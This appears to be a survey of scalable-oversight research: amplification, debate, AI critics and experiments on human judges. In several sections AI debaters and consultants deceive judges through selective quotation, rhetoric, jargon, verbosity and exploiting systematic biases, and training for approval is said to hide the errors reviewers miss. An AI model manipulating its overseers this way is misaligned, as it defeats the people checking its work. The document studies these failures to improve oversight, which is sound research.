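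Their example of a real problem is comparing two designs for a public transport system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness splits again into which passengers each design serves badly, how many people would use it and how often it would break down. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because X can learn from ten copies of itself working together even if they do only 10% better than one. In OpenAI's announcement of the method, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had explored both amplification and debate only "in a preliminary way".

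### The whole tree or one branch

The charity's ledger of 1,024 receipts shows how amplification and debate differ in the amount of work they require. Repeatedly halving the ledger until single receipts remain produces a tree with 1,024 leaves. The table gives the work needed for one answer about the total.

| Procedure | Splits | Receipts read | Additions done or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and helpers work through the whole tree | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
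| Debate over a false total | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One training example for the full ledger in iterated amplification | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Debate takes this little work only if the debaters already know the subtotals. Iterated amplification saves work by splitting the problem only once per example. X first learns to add two receipts, then uses that skill to learn to add four, and after ten such stages it can total the ledger. This moves the work into training, where each stage takes many examples and relies on the stage before it.

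Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large change to a program. The reviewing debater objects that one function returns a wrong value. The debater who wrote the code traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to a library that the function calls, then to which version of that library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. Under amplification, helpers would examine all the functions. This takes far more work, but it might find a bug that the reviewer didn't suspect and so wouldn't have raised.

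The helpers also have different incentives from debaters. A debater answers subquestions while defending a position on the main question, so it has an incentive to slant its answers to support that position. In amplification, a separate copy of X answers each subquestion and has no position to defend. X learns by imitation, so it isn't rewarded for being persuasive. This advantage comes from imitation rather than from splitting up the question. Christiano and colleagues expect that for many important tasks developers would instead learn a reward function from the team's judgments and train X to maximize it. X would then be rewarded for impressing the team, much as a model trained by RLHF is rewarded for impressing its raters.

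### Critiques for human raters

In the simplest form of amplification, one helper answers one subquestion, "What is wrong with this answer?" Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters listed every flaw they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries with critiques, compared with 54% without.

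Raters could report more flaws by accepting invented ones. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues asked writers to plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted raters found it 27% of the time. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the help led raters to find more real flaws without making their criticisms noticeably worse. The study did not test whether raters reached better verdicts. Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

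"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" found that a model could often tell that a summary was flawed but fail to write a critique that named the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. It would also limit a debate, because a critic that detects an error but cannot explain it gives the judge nothing to check.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, CriticGPT, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and then rate critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors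 did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They were not more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

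CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers that much in only 6% of cases, but the two groups of answers differ because the 24% covers only those CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because it was too expensive to test this by training one model with assisted ratings and another without. They warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. Elasky and colleagues have since paired a critic with an AI judge instead of a person.

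### Raters who agree with their helper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that has "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences on which their fact-checking model was least confident. Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, while raters who saw only the model's search results and the quotations it selected were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence improved their accuracy when the model's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

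Other raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict. They were right on up to 86% of the sentences the model got right, but did worse than unassisted raters on the rest, and showed no significant gain overall. Another group saw a full case for each verdict, which amounts to a single-turn debate. Adding the opposing case removed both the harm from the model's errors and the help from its correct verdicts. These raters did about as well as unassisted raters and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence.

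Evidence also stopped helping raters as they gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence in that round made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance that splits up the task. Its 416 raters worked on 3,957 items, including possibly deceptive answers and unsafe plans for AI agents. For some raters, Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Other raters chose among three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale.

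| Share of items that three raters got right by vote | Alone | With subtasks | With candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| Items that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% | – |
| Items that Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | – | 20.6% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 84.9% | 81.2% |

Assisted raters agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they corrected far fewer of its errors, a large change that the overall figures don't show. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, and other differences between the conditions may have contributed. In the subtask condition, the model split up the task, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' method the person does. On the questions about cultural knowledge, the model had also already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed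 its work. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of answers that a helper fills in beforehand than about what happens when a person splits up the task.

### Critiques of critiques

A critique also needs checking, which may be easier than checking the original answer because the critique points to the steps that matter. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 32 graduates, using five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers before giving a verdict, and others read two answers and two of those verdicts before giving theirs. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for the first round of verdicts and 90.6% for the second.

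The last figure draws on the work of five people. A majority vote of five independent answers reached 81.8%, so most of the rise came from using more people. Critiques of critiques beat the vote by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points across the five subjects, where 1.6 points is one of the 64 questions per subject.

The graduates then read answers and critiques by Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that outperformed them on the questions chosen for this part.

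| What people read | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| The model's answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Also its critiques of those answers | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| Also its critiques of those critiques | 65.6% | 71.9% |

Qwen's own accuracy stayed between 62% and 68%, so people could improve a little on a model that outperformed them. Most of the gain came from reading Qwen's answers. Further layers helped in one subject and hurt in the other. Wen and colleagues had also removed the questions that the model always or never got right.

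AI models did worse when they also took over the last step. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when given one right answer and one wrong one, but 1.1% of the time when given two wrong answers. Models have improved greatly since then, but a chain of critiques will still tend to repeat an error that all the first answers share.

Recursive critique, like debate, follows one line of argument deeper instead of covering every part of the question. Unlike a judge who must name a winner, a critic may reject both answers or accept a point the answers share.

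### Debates that split claims

A team at OpenAI had combined splitting with debate in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team began with free-form debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Even able judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right side. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points in their arguments.

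The team then made the debaters split their arguments. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objected to the other's claims. A debater could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided only the last round, which settled the whole debate.

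Splitting created a new problem because short claims are ambiguous. Suppose the dishonest debater says the ice cube's volume shrinks as it melts. If the honest debater attacks the claim, the dishonest debater can say "volume" meant the ice alone or the ice with its bubble, whichever is more convenient. Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the dishonest debater from the moment it made the claim. The copy must say what "volume" meant without knowing how the debate went on, and the honest debater can quote any contradiction to the judge. Human debaters have to improvise this, for example by debating in teams of two, whereas an AI system can restart from an earlier point in the conversation.

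In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Nobody could write out or read such a proof, but separate copies of a debater can each answer questions about a piece of it, and their answers will conflict if the proof is false. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they did not measure by how much. They had replaced statistical comparisons with quick internal trials, aiming for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They then ran into obfuscated arguments.

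Prover-estimator debate also combines splitting a problem into subproblems with a contest between two AIs. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' programming example, the programmer has to supply so many tests that the reviewer's doubts about any single test hardly matter. The evidence for this design consists of the theorem and Guan and Hou's small training experiment, which did not compare it with amplification.

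Another hybrid gives the judge helpers. The debate would narrow the question to one claim, such as which version of a library is installed. The helpers would then find documents or split that claim further, without having to check the others. The closest test is Jain and colleagues' one-turn debate, which showed raters evidence and reasoning for both verdicts. This worked less well than showing them evidence alone.

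Such a judge could also adopt the helpers' errors, as Shi and colleagues' raters appear to have done. Choosing a helper from a different company than the debaters would only partly reduce this problem. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with models' at about 0.41. A person who forms a view before consulting the helper may therefore contribute more than a second model.

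### Skilled opponents and questions that split

Amplification and the structured forms of debate both need questions that people can break into parts. Buhl and colleagues worry that some judgments, such as a researcher's taste in projects, may be hard to defend step by step. In the transport example, splitting the question makes each part clearer, but whoever combines the answers still has to weigh convenience for some passengers against cost for everyone. X imitates only the team's answers, so it might learn to make such judgments without breaking them into steps. That would make X more useful, but a person could no longer check its answer by following the steps.

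Errors add up in both methods. If a reader gets each receipt right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoils the total, someone who works through the whole tree gets the right total only 36% of the time. Training adds further errors. In the puzzle about moving items, the team needed several correct answers from X, so at each level it was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down. X was then slightly less accurate than the team it imitated.

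In a debate, the opponent has to choose the false half ten times in a row. An opponent who chooses correctly 90% of the time reaches the false receipt in 35% of debates. Debate therefore tolerates a 10% error rate at each choice about as well as the full tree tolerates a 0.1% error rate at each receipt. An opponent who can only guess will almost never find the error, but careful helpers who read every receipt still would.

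## Do debates help people reach the right answer?

A debater who finds a false piece of evidence still has to get the judge to recognize that it is false. Since 2022, several research groups have measured how often people judge debates correctly and compared that with the accuracy of other ways of reaching a verdict.

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People can usually answer the questions after reading the whole story, but often can't after only skimming it. For each debate, the researchers kept the right answer and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. A judge who has not read the story stands in for a supervisor who knows less than the AI systems.

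### Short written arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with a very simple form of debate. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be at most 500 characters long and was supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus of $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

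The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds to search the story and decide. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with only the story, 72.3% to 74.0% when workers also had both writers' quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. Of 91 workers who later answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

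The two writers worked separately, so neither replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. In one story, a machine has captured a ship's passengers and begs them not to hurt themselves because its masters would be displeased. The question is what the machine's main concern is. One writer argued that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters. The other quoted the same line to argue that the masters must be bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed. In rebuttal, the first writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

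The judges in this second experiment were the best 16 of 32 freelancers, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. With the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. Larger penalties for wrong answers led judges to abstain more often, but the arguments still had no clear effect. Weak writing probably doesn't explain this, since reviewers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and rated those for the right answers higher.

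### Live debates between people

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up in 2023. Their judges could not open the story at all, but could question the debaters after each round and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

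Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They almost always began with close to 50% confidence in each answer because they didn't know the story. Some questions were ambiguous, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even people who knew the story would match the answer key only 92.5% of the time. By that estimate, debate achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over guessing, and consultancy about 56%.

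Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The experiment's scoring rule penalises confident mistakes and extra rounds. Under this rule, a judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure the consultancy judges would have done better on average by stopping at once with 50% on each answer.

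Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled AI systems to be better at hiding evidence as consultants and better at finding it as honest debaters. If so, debate's lead over consultancy would grow, though dishonest debaters would improve too.

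Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it lied so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it was a consultant for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

The human result also has some weaknesses. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies didn't start until June, and the group of debaters changed in between. Several judges had also helped design the experiment. Partial controls supported the main finding, but a larger experiment with independent judges would be stronger evidence.

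### AI debaters who argue well

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with AI debaters. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy that could not see the story picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. A consultant had 300 words per round, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

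The human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only a question and its two answers were right 60% of the time, though they answered a separate set of 24 questions. Judges who could question the debaters were as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript, which is surprising because asking questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. When they worked from transcripts, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time.

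Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge's task harder. They entered 20 AI debaters, built from four models, in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and gave them chess-style Elo ratings based on how often they won, whichever answer they were defending. Higher-rated debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the right answer. When a debater faced a copy of itself, the judge was right more often if the debater's rating was higher. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

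This pattern fits the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but most of the evidence for it comes from AI judges. In one check, human judges did significantly worse with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the theory predicts. But they did about equally well with both of the weaker debaters, which AI judges had rated far apart, at 79 and −60 (GPT-4-Turbo had 141). People and AI judges therefore seem to find different things persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo also quoted the story more accurately than the weaker models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

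### Claims that people already disagree about

Judges may already have strong opinions about a public controversy, unlike an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer infectious particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The debaters and consultants could cite reference sources.

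| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points, and not statistically significant, among sceptical ones. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies, compared with 8.6% of their debates. Holding the mainstream view of the pandemic gave them little protection against a consultant who was wrong about a specific claim.

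Debate's lead also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right in 84% of consultancies when the consultant defended the truth, but in only 37% when it did not. If judges trusted every consultant to the same degree, they would have been as accurate as in debate with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, and more accurate with a more reliable one. This matters because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people who use AI advice are usually in the position of a consultancy judge, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The experiments show that an opponent helps when the adviser is often wrong, but not that replacing a mostly reliable adviser with a debate would help.

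Rahman and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge and told it to answer as a person with the same age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 as one of the human judges. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%.

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they did not make it judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdict in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges deciding independently, one right 70% of the time and the other 78%, would agree in about 61% of cases just because both are usually right. The persona judges are therefore poor evidence of how a particular group of people would react to a debate. GPT-4o could also have learned many of the facts about COVID-19 in training,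 so the persona judges' higher accuracy may not come from following the arguments better.

### Who the judges were

The judges changed along with the debates, so no single difference explains why arguments had no effect in 2022 but debates beat consultancy in 2023. Parrish and colleagues' first judges had passed a short reading test and worked under a time limit. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each right answer, or about $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. In a pilot, extending the time limit to as much as two minutes made almost no difference.

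Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score and told them the right answer after every session so that they could improve. The judges' skill varied widely. The best two judged a combined 36 debates without a mistake, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Better selection or training might therefore have raised the overall accuracy of 84%.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their verdicts best. These judges practised for five weeks before the main test. Judging took over 1,000 hours for 6,476 verdicts across the whole project, or at least nine minutes per verdict. Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, mainly for their beliefs, and did not look for medical knowledge. Their sessions took about 11 minutes each.

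At $16.40 an hour, a ten-minute verdict would cost about $2.70. That is cheap for deciding whether to run a risky program, but 100,000 such verdicts for training a model would cost over $270,000. The best human results also come from practised judges, and a developer in a hurry might instead hire people more like the workers of 2022.

### Did the arguments help, or the quotations?

Kenton and colleagues raised an objection in 2024 that applies to the most encouraging of these results. The judges could not see the story, so debate may have helped only by showing them the decisive lines. If so, we could infer little from the results about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow it, such as someone reading a long mathematical proof.

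Several findings support the objection. In both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the arguments added nothing once judges had the quotations. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also did better with evidence alone than with evidence and a case for each side. In a test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did best when debaters could only quote, less well when debaters could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. The debaters' own words mostly helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues did not repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey reported relying mostly on the quotations.

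The main reply is that consultants could quote too. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant could quote as much in a round as two debaters together, and consultants used more of the allowance, averaging 402 characters of new quotation per round against 362 in debates. Consultancies also ran longer, so their judges saw more of the story (5.8%, compared with 3.5% for judges of debates) but still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an able opponent had the chance to refute it and did not, so a debater needs less evidence to support it.

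The reply shows that the amount of quotation cannot explain debate's advantage over consultancy, but the choice of quotations still might. A dishonest consultant can fill the quotation allowance with passages that suit the wrong answer and leave out the one that settles the question. Such selective quotation was a common cause of wrong consultancy verdicts in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and it contributed to 74% of them in Khan and colleagues'. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can win by quoting the missing passage, so the judge is much more likely to see it.

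Part of the purpose of debate is to bring out hidden facts. In the holiday example, Bob wins by mentioning the expedited passport, which the judge did not know about, rather than by finding a flaw in Alice's logic. The positive experiments are therefore good evidence that two opponents will reveal more of the relevant facts than one adviser defending one side. They are much weaker evidence that people can use a debate to find a mistake in reasoning when they already have all the evidence.

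They also depend on quotations that a program can check. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Even verified quotations cannot prove that a story never mentions bounty hunters, so a judge who cannot read the story has to take the debater's word for it. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

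Results have been less encouraging in experiments where no text is hidden from the judge. In OpenAI's physics debates, everyone could see the whole problem, and even able judges were unreliable. Khan and colleagues tested debates between copies of GPT-4 on ten standard sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found an improvement on only one. Because the judge could ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, the researchers switched to questions about stories the judge couldn't see.

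People did improve in a newer experiment without a source text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged debates on little-known scientific developments, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debaters still knew facts that the judges did not know and could not look up, so this gain may also have come from new information rather than better scrutiny of the arguments.

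## How far can persuasion and bias mislead a human judge?

Judges who have all the facts can still go wrong if a debater's wording, confidence or volume of argument sways them. The harm depends partly on whether their mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose each judge decides 80% of debates correctly. If every judge has a 20% chance of error in each debate, independently of the others, a majority vote of five judges raises accuracy to 94%. If all the judges get the same debates wrong, accuracy stays at 80%. Another round of debate may likewise help a judge who misread a sentence, but do little for one with a misconception that a debater keeps appealing to.

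Training debaters to win makes judges' systematic errors worse. A debater cannot learn to exploit random slips, because nothing predicts them. But if the 20 misjudged debates have something in common, such as a kind of statistic that people misread, a debater rewarded for winning can learn to use it in other debates. The second group's accuracy could then fall far below 80%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same process in AI-written research, where training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

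### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway people judging a debate, using four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Each debater recounted the facts, argued its case and gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes during a cocktail party. The culprit wears pointed heels that leave marks in the thick carpet, and the innocent suspect, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

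The researchers generated a plain debate for each story, then had a model rewrite one debater's argument and rebuttal with one of four manipulations. They made two versions of each manipulation for each side, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones. Each judge read one debate but not the story behind it. The researchers excluded 31 people who failed a comprehension check or read too fast, which left 369 judges.

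| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept measuring later evidence against its opening point | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of argument, such as a false choice between two explanations | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
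| Verbosity | Added a further reason, with more facts to support it | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift toward the manipulating speaker (p = 0.002). None of the four manipulations had a significant effect on its own, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one, and their effects did not differ detectably. Judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in the plain debates, so compared with those debates, manipulation helped only the second speaker. That may be chance, because only 72 people judged the plain debates, but it makes the gain over plain speech less certain.

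Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six AI judges switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it; otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and an ordinary wordy or jargon-filled speech would probably move people less. But training could produce a larger effect, because debaters in training also keep whatever works, and they would make far more attempts against the judge who decides their reward.

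Two features of the design probably made the manipulations more effective than they would be in a real debate. The opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain version, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or put the jargon into ordinary words. The verbose debaters also gave the judge an extra relevant reason, so a judge who moved towards them was partly responding to evidence.

The manipulations did not lower overall accuracy, because the researchers applied them equally often to the true and the false accusation. Judges were right in about 51% of debates with or without them, hardly better than guessing. If training made both debaters equally good at rhetoric, much of the effect of rhetoric might cancel out in the same way, but not if false answers were easier to make persuasive than true ones.

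Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Most people chose the same wrong suspect on the hardest story, so adding judges would make the wrong verdict more likely. If five such judges voted independently and the majority decided, accuracy on that story would fall from 29% to about 15%, while on the easiest it would rise from 72% to about 86%.

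Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order, but it may be due to the stories being debated. The order was the same in every debate about a given story, and the truthful debater spoke first for the two stories that judges found easiest.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

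A judge may also favour one side before the debate begins. People who know that an AI system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) with 106 British freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave another estimate.

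Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

GPT-4 was wrong on 12 questions. Participants' average confidence in these answers rose after they read them, and rose again after they did their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing can be weak evidence that an answer is right, but people who weighed their findings correctly would on average lose confidence in a wrong answer, at least on the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used. Participants must therefore have counted irrelevant or misleading findings as support. Their research still had some value, since it raised their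 confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with the older GPT-3.5 model about similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Others also saw a model-written argument for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

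Neither experiment tested a debate with rebuttals, but both used a more demanding comparison than most debate experiments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. They also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they asked the chatbot nothing. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's view on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the chatbot was useless. But deferring when unsure would stop working as oversight once the AI knew more than the judge about almost everything.

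### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems are more persuasive in writing than the best human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

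In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared when it could send only messages of about 50 words at a human pace. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, whereas the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether people thought a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were false.

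These experiments measured one-sided persuasion rather than debate, and most of the policies had no correct answer, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. A debate gives both sides the same word limit, which removes the advantage of writing more. But debaters still have an incentive to make many short claims, since an opponent with the same number of words may have room to refute only a few. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That would not help in debate training, where the verdict is used as a reward long before the effect fades.

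### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how a debate protocol could tolerate people who are systematically wrong about some questions. As in doubly-efficient debate, he starts with a procedure, M, that queries a human oracle, H, many times. Irving calls M a verifier and assumes that it would give a safe answer if anyone could run it in full. For each question, H gives a distribution over possible answers.

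For M's answer to be safe, the procedure has to cope with both kinds of human error. It can reduce noise by asking the same question repeatedly. To get around a systematic error, it has to ask different questions. Irving considers this too much to expect of most procedures and starts instead from a weaker one, N, which is safe only if people make no errors or only random ones. The proposal is to strengthen N using one assumption:

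H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Nobody needs to know which questions these are. Suppose Alice is trying to show that a claim is true and Bob is trying to refute it. Bob gets a new power: he chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to people, he can replace their answer with his own. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions:

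Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If people are wrong on no more than that fraction, an honest Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from human error. But a dishonest Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can therefore win only if her argument survives the replacement of any set of answers of that size.

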